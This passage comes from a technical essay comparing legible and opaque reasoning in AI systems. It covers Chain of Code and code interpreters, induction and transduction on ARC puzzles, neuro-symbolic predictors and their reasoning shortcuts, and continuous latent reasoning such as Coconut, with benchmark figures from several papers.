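This keeps the soft computation where a reader can find it. In another example, the question is how many fruits someone has, given an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. Chain of Code answers 7, so it did not count the pepper. A botanist would count it and answer 8, and the trace shows which line to dispute. But the trace records only True or False for each item, without a reason, so the judgement itself is no more legible than a bare answer.

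Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done poorly. With text-davinci-003, Chain of Code averaged 84 per cent and chain of thought 72. Each part of the method scored lower on its own. Python alone reached 48 per cent, because it failed completely on most tasks that required judgement. Having the model simulate every line while tracking the state gave 63 per cent.

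Chain of Code scored 95 per cent on the algorithmic tasks, compared with 71 for prose. The two methods tied at 74 on the twelve language tasks, but that tie depends on one task, choosing the correct order of adjectives. Chain of Code scored 98 per cent on that task, for which the program can contain an explicit ranking, and prose scored 64. Chain of Code did worse than prose on eight of the other eleven tasks, and its largest loss was 55 per cent to 70 on a task about humorous changes to names.

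These results also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. On five of the algorithmic tasks, the same program works for every question and only the input changes. The examples already contained that program, written by a person, so the model mostly had to copy it, and Chain of Code scored close to 100 per cent. When Li and colleagues took the examples from different tasks, Chain of Code's overall average fell from 84 to 61 per cent, while chain of thought's fell from 72 to 55. With a version of Google's PaLM 2, Chain of Code fell from 78 to 47 and chain of thought from 61 to 47, which removed the advantage. Chain of Code was therefore more brittle when the examples changed, although it never scored below chain of thought.

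### When models choose for themselves

By 2024, some models could decide whether to run code. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) found that they often decided badly. With a code interpreter available, OpenAI's GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and large ones with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which it still multiplied in text even though they were too large for it to do so reliably. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes.

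Simply telling a model to use code did not fix the problem. In the game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o solved 23 per cent of puzzles when told to use text and only 5 per cent when told to use code. It solved 88 per cent with a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building systems of several models.

The difference is whether the code searches for an answer or only checks a guess. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which comes to 13 rather than 24, and wrote a program to check it. A useful program tries every arrangement until it finds one that works, such as 12 × 6 ÷ (4 − 1). Both programs are legible and run correctly, but the first leaves all the searching to the model. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) likewise attributes many failures to using code as a calculator where an algorithm would work better,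 or the reverse. The system is brittle because its success rate can range from 5 to 88 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt, even though its interpreter is completely reliable.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on GSM-Hard with code and 80 with text, a gap of 2 points compared with Codex's 38. GPT-4o scored between 78 and 83 per cent with all ten prompting methods. The scores may be this close partly because they are near a ceiling, if many of the questions have faulty answers or make no sense.

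On questions about dates, the advantage reversed. Gao and colleagues had measured 76.2 per cent for programs and 64.8 for prose, but GPT-4o scored 64 per cent with code and 88 with text. The two papers used different prompts, so the exact change means little. Still, date questions need only simple arithmetic, which newer models can do without running code, and some understanding of how people describe dates, which is awkward to put into code.

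### Reasoning models with an interpreter

Current reasoning models usually mix the two formats. They write some prose, run a short program, read its output and continue. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that formed conjectures and tested them with small programs before settling on an approach. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha et al., 2026) reports that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Seeing the output before continuing gives a model a chance to repair a bad program, which PAL's single run did not.

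How often a model runs code does not reliably indicate how well it reasons. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two open models that both scored 99.2 per cent on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. One ran code on 99.7 per cent of problems and the other on 66.4 per cent.

Executing programs exactly gives less of an advantage on long, mechanical procedures than it once did, but probably still gives some. On a subset of Tong and colleagues' problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 per cent in prose and 54.0 per cent when Python ran its programs. The Python score covers only 324 of the 350 problems, and counting the missing ones as failures lowers it to 50.0 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7 per cent in prose and 77.5 per cent with Python, but the prose score covers 330 problems and the Python score only 138. Claude may have answered different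 problems with each method, so comparing its two scores is of little use.

Access to an interpreter can also change the kind of reasoning a model offers. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. Average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent with an interpreter. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which rose from 45.1 to 64.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4, which rose from 28.0 to 40.5. The other five models changed by less than five points, and one of them got slightly worse.

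Arithmetic errors became rarer, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. For example, a model asked to find a minimum and prove it may write a program that calculates the value at many points and reports the smallest. Anyone can rerun the program and confirm its output, but even if the answer is right, the program doesn't prove that no untried point has a smaller value.

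It is not clear how serious this problem is. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare solutions that reached correct answers with and without an interpreter. It chose the ones written without an interpreter 52.4 per cent of the time, which is close to even. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from the interpreter, it more often chose the solutions written with one. The reasoning did look worse on problems where models ran more programs, but those problems may have been harder.

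Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to treat program output as a hint and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, but accuracy dropped from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent. The drop could be a small legibility tax or chance. When they trained the model on pairs of better and worse explanations, the judge preferred its solutions in 58.2 per cent of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6 per cent.

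## Inferring a program or predicting the answer directly

The program for Pete's contact lenses ran without an error but gave the wrong price, and nothing in the question could have revealed the mistake. But when a problem comes with worked examples, a system can run a program on them first and discard it if its answers are wrong.

The ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles have this form. The AI researcher François Chollet published them in 2019 to test whether a system can handle tasks that nobody could have prepared it for. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid. The test-taker then gets two attempts to produce the output for a new input grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules require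 only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

### Grey cells and checkerboards

In one puzzle, the inputs are 3 × 3 grids of black and grey cells and the outputs are 6 × 6. With a dot for black, # for grey, B for blue and R for red, one of its examples looks like this:

```
. # .        . . B R . .
# # #        . . R B . .
. # .        B R B R B R
             R B R B R B
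             . . B R . .
             . . R B . .
```

Each black cell becomes a 2 × 2 black block, and each grey cell becomes a 2 × 2 checkerboard of blue and red.

*Transduction* means outputting the answer grid directly, without stating a rule. *Induction* means finding a rule $f$ that turns every example input into its output, and applying $f$ to the new input. If $f$ is a Python program, a person can read it and a computer can run it on the examples. A grid from transduction, like the "4" in the pencil problem, comes with no explanation.

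*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows two programs for the checkerboard puzzle. Both reproduce the examples, but one measures the input grid and makes the output twice as large, while the other has the sizes 3 and 6 written into it. Given a 4 × 4 grid, the second program would ignore the last row and column and return a wrong grid without an error. Its comments also describe a diagonal pattern repeating across the grid, which the code doesn't implement, and running the program can't reveal this mismatch.

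### One model trained in two ways

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with most other things held equal. For each of 100 ARC training puzzles, they wrote one Python program that solves the puzzle and another that generates new input grids. Language models recombined these into 100,000 new puzzles, each with its own programs. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on the same puzzles, one to write the program that solves the puzzle and the other to output the answer grid.

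The test was a separate set of 400 harder ARC puzzles. The table gives the percentage that each copy solved within two attempts, and the percentage for a system that combines them.

| | Weaker training data | Better training data |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 11.07 | 18.78 |
| Transduction | 13.50 | 15.25 |
| Combination | 19.50 | 26.50 |

The better training data used descriptions of new puzzles generated by GPT-4 instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It raised induction by 7.7 points and transduction by less than two, so induction depended much more on the quality of its training data. Induction, the more legible method, scored slightly below transduction with the original data and above it with the better data. The two methods did not use equal computation, though, since the induction model could write 2,048 programs per puzzle while the transduction model kept only 20 candidate grids.

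Surprisingly, the two copies solved mostly different puzzles. With the better data, their separate scores add up to about 34 per cent, and the combination solved 26.5 per cent. The two copies can therefore have solved at most about 7.5 per cent of the puzzles in common, less than half of either copy's total.

Training starts from random values, so any two networks will differ somewhat by chance. Li and colleagues therefore trained many copies of each kind from different starting values. The puzzles that one program writer solved were a good guide to which puzzles other program writers would solve, but not to which ones the direct predictors would solve.

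In theory, this difference should vanish with unlimited training data, because a large enough network can approximate any function, so both copies should arrive at the same answers. But Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference comes from the problems and not from the particular solver. If the theory holds in practice, stronger models should have less need to combine the two methods.

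### Falling back on direct prediction

The combined system tries induction first. Let $F$ be the set of sampled programs that turn every example input into the right output, and let $x$ be the new input grid. The system's answer is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f(x), \text{ with } f \text{ drawn at random from } F & \text{if } F \text{ is not empty} \\ \text{the direct predictor's most likely grid} & \text{if } F \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

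The system tries programs first because it can test them against the examples. If none fits, the system can detect that induction has failed. The direct predictor always returns a grid, but the system has no comparable test for whether that grid is right.

About 9 per cent of the programs that fitted the examples still got the new grid wrong. For one puzzle, a program counted the purple cells in a shape and coloured the shape yellow for up to 10 cells, green for 11 to 20 and red for 21 to 30. This reproduced the few examples, but the puzzle's actual rule was different. A reader might well be suspicious of such arbitrary cut-offs, but would have no such clue if the direct predictor produced a wrong grid.

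About half of these errors came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would remove them. The others do more harm because a wrong program that fits the examples also stops the system from trying direct prediction.

### Counting cells and judging shapes

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of similar puzzles that each isolate one concept, to see which concepts suited which method. Inferring a program worked better for concepts such as counting, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Counting takes a line of Python, but a definition of "more horizontal" has to cover ragged and slanted shapes that a person judges at a glance.

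Direct prediction did particularly well on this collection. Li and colleagues think this is because the puzzles don't require combining several concepts, which programs do better. For example, a program can find the largest object, count its holes and recolour it accordingly, with each operation passing an exact result to the next. Their explanation is plausible, but this collection can't test it because each puzzle involves only one concept.

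The researchers doubted that better program search or more training data alone would be enough. They proposed programs whose basic operations are neural networks. Chain of Code approximates this when it uses a language model in place of a function that nobody can write.

### Larger and smaller budgets

Induction reached 38.0 per cent with up to 400,000 training puzzles and 20,000 programs per test puzzle. Transduction reached 29.1 per cent on its own and 43.0 per cent with two additions. The first was *test-time training*, which briefly retrains the network on variations of the test puzzles' examples, treating one example as the question. The second was to pose each puzzle several times, with the colours swapped or the grid flipped along its diagonal, and to prefer the most common answer. This partly makes up for having no program to test, since an answer that depends on the choice of colours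 is probably wrong.

The combination solved 56.75 per cent, close to the average person's 60.2 but far below the best person's 97.8. This larger experiment is less controlled than the first because the direct predictor also trained on 100,000 examples that the program writer was not trained on.

Induction's accuracy fell more than transduction's when computation was limited. For the official contest, Li and colleagues cut the search to fewer than 400 programs per puzzle and left out test-time training. Induction then solved 14 per cent of the public puzzles and transduction solved 32.25 per cent. On the contest's 100 hidden puzzles, induction solved 4 per cent, transduction 18 per cent, and the combination 19 per cent. Induction lost a larger share of its accuracy than transduction on the hidden puzzles. This may reflect brittleness under distribution shift, but induction solved only four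 hidden puzzles, too few to measure such a loss, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that the sets differ in difficulty.

Other teams in the 2024 contest had similar results. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entries that used only programs and the best that used only direct prediction each scored around 40 per cent. The top scores, including the winning team's 53.5 per cent, came from combining the two.

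Systems that combine the two approaches can have very different designs, however. *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) classifies the winning team's system as one that used induction only to produce extra training data for a direct predictor. Someone who doubted one of its answers would have no program to inspect.

### Switching between steps

Zenkner and colleagues also object to the fallback rule itself, because it uses one method or the other for the whole problem. If a task has five steps and the program writer can't find the third, the four it could have written go unused.

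The TIIPS system switches between the methods within a problem. It first tries to write the program unaided. If that fails, it starts again, and a neural network predicts what the data should look like after the first step. The program writer looks for an operation that produces this, then continues unaided from the operation's output. If this fails too, the network guides the first two steps, and so on. The network's predictions only guide the search, so the result is always a program that a reader can check.

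The team tested TIIPS on tasks that transform lists of numbers, including longer tasks and combinations of operations that training had not covered. They compared TIIPS with program search alone and with ExeDec, a system that makes the program writer aim for the network's prediction at every step.

| | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Program search alone | 30.4% | 12.0% |
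| ExeDec | 45.2% | 11.8% |
| TIIPS | 47.5% | 20.1% |

All three were brittle under this distribution shift, but ExeDec lost about three quarters of its accuracy and the other two about three fifths. Compulsory soft predictions helped on familiar tasks but hurt when the predictions were poor. TIIPS solved 221 tasks that neither of the others solved, so it did more than pick the better of two finished answers.

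On text-editing tasks, the predictions stayed reliable even for unfamiliar combinations. ExeDec and TIIPS both averaged about 86 per cent, while program search alone reached only 6 per cent.

### ARC in late 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the contests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 per cent on the original puzzles in November 2026. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Contest entries, which must run on limited hardware, also improved sharply. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports 91.25 per cent for the next year's winner.

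These scores make it doubtful that the original puzzles still require a separate program writer and direct predictor. But we can't tell from them how a model found each answer. It may have worked out an explicit rule in its chain of thought, or recognised the pattern and produced the grid directly.

Some systems with published designs still combine the two approaches. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program searcher with no neural network and fully readable reasoning. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, the leading neural system of the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. That score is higher than the best of 2025 but far below the best of 2026.

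Explicit programs made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games released in March 2026 in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games, where 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human newcomer. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The score rose to 95.35 per cent. The team reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result, which inflates the figure, but the model was already at its maximum reasoning setting when it scored 13.33 per cent.

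Here the model can check a program against the record of past moves, as it would against the worked examples in an ARC puzzle. If the program predicts the wrong result for a move, the model can revise it before relying on it again.

By November, models could do well without this method, but their scores still depended heavily on the software around them. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that carries its reasoning state from one move to the next, and 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model carries forward notes it selects. Reducing the reasoning to notes might have caused the 30-point gap, or the adapter might simply preserve more information.

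Code is also still useful for examining evidence. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers in the 2026 contest. Their system gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code.

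## Neural networks that feed concepts into logical rules

A program can read the colours in an ARC puzzle's grid exactly, but it can't apply a rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian" to a photograph's pixels until something has recognised the pedestrian. In *neuro-symbolic predictors*, a neural network recognises *concepts* in the input, such as pedestrians or digits, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. An expert usually writes the rules, although Bortolotti and colleagues also tried rules written by language models.

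### Adding handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built such a system to add two handwritten digits. Its training examples were pairs of images labelled only with their sum, so nothing told the network which digit each image showed. The system has one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

It means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The network handles `digit`. For each image, it outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a sum $s$ is then the total probability of all the digit pairs that produce it:

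$$P(\text{sum} = s) = \sum_{i+j=s} P(\text{first} = i)\, P(\text{second} = j)$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second image 0.1 of being a 3 and 0.9 of being a 5. A sum of 8 can come from 3 + 5, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or from 5 + 3, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so its total probability is 0.74.

If the label is 8, training adjusts the network to raise that 0.74. Slightly increasing the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the total probability by 0.9 times as much, while increasing the probability that it is a 5 raises the total by only 0.1 times as much. Training therefore mainly adjusts the network to read the first image as a 3. Over thousands of pairs, these adjustments can teach it to recognise digits that nobody has labelled.

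DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that took both images and chose among the 19 possible sums. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained it on single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers. Testing on the longer numbers required only a small change to the rules. Accuracy fell somewhat, because each sum now depended on six images, but the ordinary network did not generalise to longer numbers at all. The explicit rules made the system less brittle under this distribution shift, although the individual digits looked the same.

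### Concepts that people have labelled

Concept bottleneck models are a simpler, related design (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). People label each training image with its concepts as well as the answer. One part of the model learns to predict the concepts, and a second part learns to predict the answer from those concepts alone, instead of using written rules. In the version for knee x-rays, the second part is a small neural network, so a radiologist can read the concepts but not how the model combines them.

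Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models, which route their answers through concepts, on two tasks. The models graded arthritis in x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary end-to-end network. On the birds, the ordinary network got 82.5 per cent right. A bottleneck model got 80.1 per cent when its two parts trained together and about 76 per cent when they trained separately. The most accurate network, at 83.8 per cent, learned the concepts as a side task but did not have to route its answer through them. The bottleneck models were therefore about 2 to 8 points less accurate on birds, depending on which versions one compares.

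In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Stan and colleagues cite as a sceptic of the trade-off, argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her claim was mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of defendants' ages and previous offences. A short list of rules can do about as well as a neural network on such data, because the features are already concepts. The x-ray result extends her argument to images, which consist of pixels rather than meaningful features, but under favourable conditions, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. Birds, by contrast, may differ in ways that the 112 attributes leave out.

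A person can also overwrite a concept that the model got wrong and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This works only if the unit labelled "bone spur" represents bone spurs. In one version of the model, training gave the concepts very little weight, and inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse.

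Later critics doubted that the labels fit even in ordinary versions. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This may be because, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out, a unit can predict its concept well and still carry other information. The 2025 paper's remedy is to require that the concept also predict the unit.

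Bottleneck models were less brittle in one test of changed backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The best bottleneck models got 51.8 per cent right, compared with 37.3 per cent for the ordinary network. Each species had appeared against only one kind of background in training, but a concept such as black wings had appeared against many because many species share it. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

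### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so most neuro-symbolic predictors learn from final answers alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this can lead to *reasoning shortcuts*, which are ways of recognising concepts that fit the training answers as well as possible but get the concepts wrong.

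Suppose two images, a and b, each show a 0 or a 1, and the rule is "a XOR b", which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose also that a network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The table shows what happens when the same network later supplies the concepts for "a AND b", which is 1 only when both are 1.

| True a, b | Network's a, b | XOR: correct / system | AND: correct / system |
|---|---|---|---|
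| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / **0** |

The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. It still gets every XOR answer right, because swapping both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, but it gets AND wrong on two of the four inputs. More training data for XOR can't help, because the table already covers every possible input. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as this one in XOR.

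Marconato and colleagues give a way to count the shortcuts. Let $\beta$ be the rule, and let $\alpha$ map the true concepts $g$ to the ones the network reports. The training answers can't rule out $\alpha$ if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

For XOR, each of the four pairs can map to either of the two pairs with the same answer, so $2^4 = 16$ mappings give the right answers, but only one of them reads every pair correctly. If a single network reads both images separately, only the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain.

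This explains why DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums. It uses the same network for both images, and the training data included every pair of digits, so a sum of 0 identifies the zeros, a sum of 1 then identifies the ones, and so on. Marconato and colleagues found that no training runs ended in a shortcut when systems processed each digit separately, compared with between 83 and 100 per cent, depending on the system, when they didn't.

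If a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still correctly makes the car stop. But an ambulance that uses the same network with an extra rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency could drive into a pedestrian.

The derivation "red light, therefore stop" is legible and, unlike some chains of thought, faithful. But in the rules, "red light" is an arbitrary label, as predicates were in Prover9, and nothing in the training tied it to actual red lights. The logic contains no error, so a person could catch a wrong label only by looking at the road.

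### Unfamiliar pairs of digits

In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) measured how much shortcuts matter when the inputs change. They trained several systems on MNIST-Half, a version of the addition task with only the digits 0 to 4. The training pairs were 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums identify 0 and 1, but a system that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gets every sum right.

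The comparison included Semantic Loss, which uses the rules only during training, as a penalty for contradictory outputs. A neural network then outputs the sum directly. The researchers' own system, NeSyDM, predicts the digits in several steps, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones. The figures are percentages, and NeSyDM's come from the version that did better on new pairs.

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | NeSyDM |
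|---|---|---|---|
| Sums right, familiar pairs | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Digits right, familiar pairs | 42.8 | 42.9 | 71.2 |
| Sums right, new pairs | 5.8 | 0.5 | 28.3 |
| Digits right, new pairs | 39.0 | 38.9 | 61.8 |

DeepProbLog's scores are almost exactly what the shortcut would produce. Zeros and ones make up three sevenths of the digits in the familiar pairs, or 42.9 per cent, so the network apparently read those correctly and misread nearly all the others. Of the 18 new pairs, counting both orders, the shortcut gives the right sum only for 1 + 1, which would be an accuracy of 5.6 per cent.

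A system that looked almost perfect on familiar pairs was therefore extremely brittle, and its readable rules didn't reveal the problem. But the experiment doesn't show that the rules caused the brittleness. Semantic Loss, whose final answer comes from a neural network, did even worse on new pairs, and the comparison included no ordinary end-to-end network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) found that purely neural models also struggle to learn good concepts. MNIST-Half's training pairs were also chosen to make shortcuts possible, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about typical tasks.

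### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this on BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images for which a system must decide which of four driving actions are safe. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its F1 for actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The system became more legible because its concepts were closer to their intended meanings, with a small loss in performance on the driving task.

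Labelling the concepts also takes a lot of work. BDD-OIA has 21 concepts and about 16,000 training images, which means about 336,000 judgements. Annotators often wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, so the system learned to predict that they were absent.

Labelling only some concepts takes less work but is less reliable. In a task that paired even digits only with even digits and odd only with odd, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.1, and partial labels alone did not raise it. It rose to 96.2 when Marconato and colleagues combined the partial labels with two training penalties. One required the system to reconstruct the image from its outputs, and the other encouraged it to use all the digits.

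Recent work tries to reduce the labelling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit as an anchor. This should work better for digits, which look much alike from one image to the next, than for a concept such as "obstacle". *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how concept bottlenecks can now avoid labels for each image by building on large models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. The bottleneck can then recognise a concept only as well as CLIP does. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes effective remedies without extensive labelling as still an open problem.

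Another approach is to train on several tasks that share concepts. Training on XOR and AND together would expose the network that swaps 0 and 1. In a test with a few pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.0 when it learned only to add and 37.6 when it learned only to multiply. When it learned both, it scored 99.8 for concepts and 100 for answers. This approach does not reduce accuracy, but somebody has to find a suitable second task and label its answers. XOR and AND would not expose a network that reads both images together and mixes up a and b, because swapping a and b doesn't change the answer to either. A car would similarly need a task in which pedestrians and red lights call for different actions.

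A system can also report that it is unsure of its concepts, but this is hard if it predicts each concept independently. Suppose the correct XOR answer is 1, and the data don't show whether the digits are 0, 1 or 1, 0. If the network gives each digit a separate 50 per cent chance of being 1, the rule returns 1 only half the time. To keep the answer right, the network has to commit to one of the two pairs without evidence for choosing it over the other.

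Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, address this by training several networks that all get the answers right but disagree about the concepts. Averaging the networks' predictions shows which concepts are in doubt. On MNIST-Half, this cut DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 69 to 37 per cent. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, which was five for the digits and twenty for BDD-OIA.

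The warning can also help people choose which objects to label. On puzzles with coloured shapes, concept accuracy was above 90 per cent after people answered 50 questions about the objects with the least certain predictions. With randomly chosen objects, it levelled off at around 75 per cent.

But knowing that a concept is doubtful doesn't correct it. In van Krieken and colleagues' comparison, DeepProbLog with BEARS got only 6.3 per cent of the new MNIST-Half sums right, barely more than DeepProbLog alone. NeSyDM did better on those sums, but on the task with separate even and odd pairs it got 98.3 per cent of the familiar sums right and almost none of the new ones.

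## Reasoning in text or in continuous vectors

A network that passes concepts to rules has to choose a label for each concept, even when the image is ambiguous. Similarly, a language model that reasons in text has to choose each word before it can compute the next. In *latent reasoning*, the model skips that choice and passes on its intermediate steps as continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. The same network can learn to reason either way, so researchers can compare the two fairly closely.

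### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Each word or word fragment enters GPT-2 as a list of 768 numbers, called its *embedding*. The network's layers combine this with the earlier words and produce another list of 768 numbers, the *hidden state*. Multiplying the hidden state by a table of weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. When the model reasons in text, it picks a word according to these scores and uses that word's embedding as the next input.

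Coconut skips the scoring, the choice and the lookup, and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $W$ the table of weights and $e$ the lookup, the next input is

$$\begin{cases} e(\text{highest-scoring word in } W h_t) & \text{in text} \\ h_t & \text{in Coconut} \end{cases}$$

Nobody knows what the right vectors are, so the model can't learn them from examples. Hao and colleagues instead start with written solutions and gradually replace the steps with vectors. In one stage of training, vectors replace the first step. In the next stage they replace the first two, and so on until only the answer remains in words. A vector only has to help the model predict the text that follows, not reproduce the step it replaced. Without this gradual schedule, the model solved 14.4 per cent of GSM8K, slightly less than a model that answered with no steps.

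### Keeping several options open

A vector can hold a mixture that no single word expresses. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with (1, 0) standing for one word and (0, 1) for another. A model reasoning in text has to pass on one word or the other, but a model reasoning in vectors can pass on (0.6, 0.4), which keeps both and gives more weight to the first.

This should help with problems that require search. Hao and colleagues created ProsQA, a set of puzzles built from facts such as "every shumpus is a yumpus". Solving one means finding a chain of facts that shows which of two categories somebody belongs to. In one puzzle, where Alex starts out in four categories, the text model followed a chain to a dead end and then invented a fact to get out of it.

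To see what Coconut's vectors contained, the researchers switched the model back to words after one vector and recorded the probability of each possible next category. Lempus was the most probable, at only 0.33. After two vectors, the model gave rorpus a probability of 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus and not from lempus, so the model's early preference for lempus had not ruled out grimpus.

In *JEPA-Reasoner*, Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2026) found such mixtures more directly in a small model that searches for paths through a tree. Its vectors tended to lie close to a blend of two neighbouring branches, and the correct branch had the larger share 99.89 per cent of the time.

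The table shows Hao and colleagues' results with GPT-2, in per cent. ProntoQA's problems have fewer false trails than ProsQA's.

| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Text | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training schedule without vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Text did better at arithmetic and Coconut did much better at search. But nearly all of Coconut's gain on search came from its training schedule, not from vectors that keep options open. The model in the last row went through the same gradual removal of written steps, with nothing in their place, so by the end it answered directly. It still scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA. With a fixed filler symbol instead of the vectors, the score was 96.6. The vectors made a real difference only on GSM8K, where they raised accuracy from 21.6 to 34.1 per cent, and text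 did better still.

The model that reasoned in legible text did score almost 20 points lower on ProsQA than the one that reasoned in continuous vectors. But it had learned to write out only one path, and a chain of thought can also list alternatives and go back to them.

### Choosing a word as error correction

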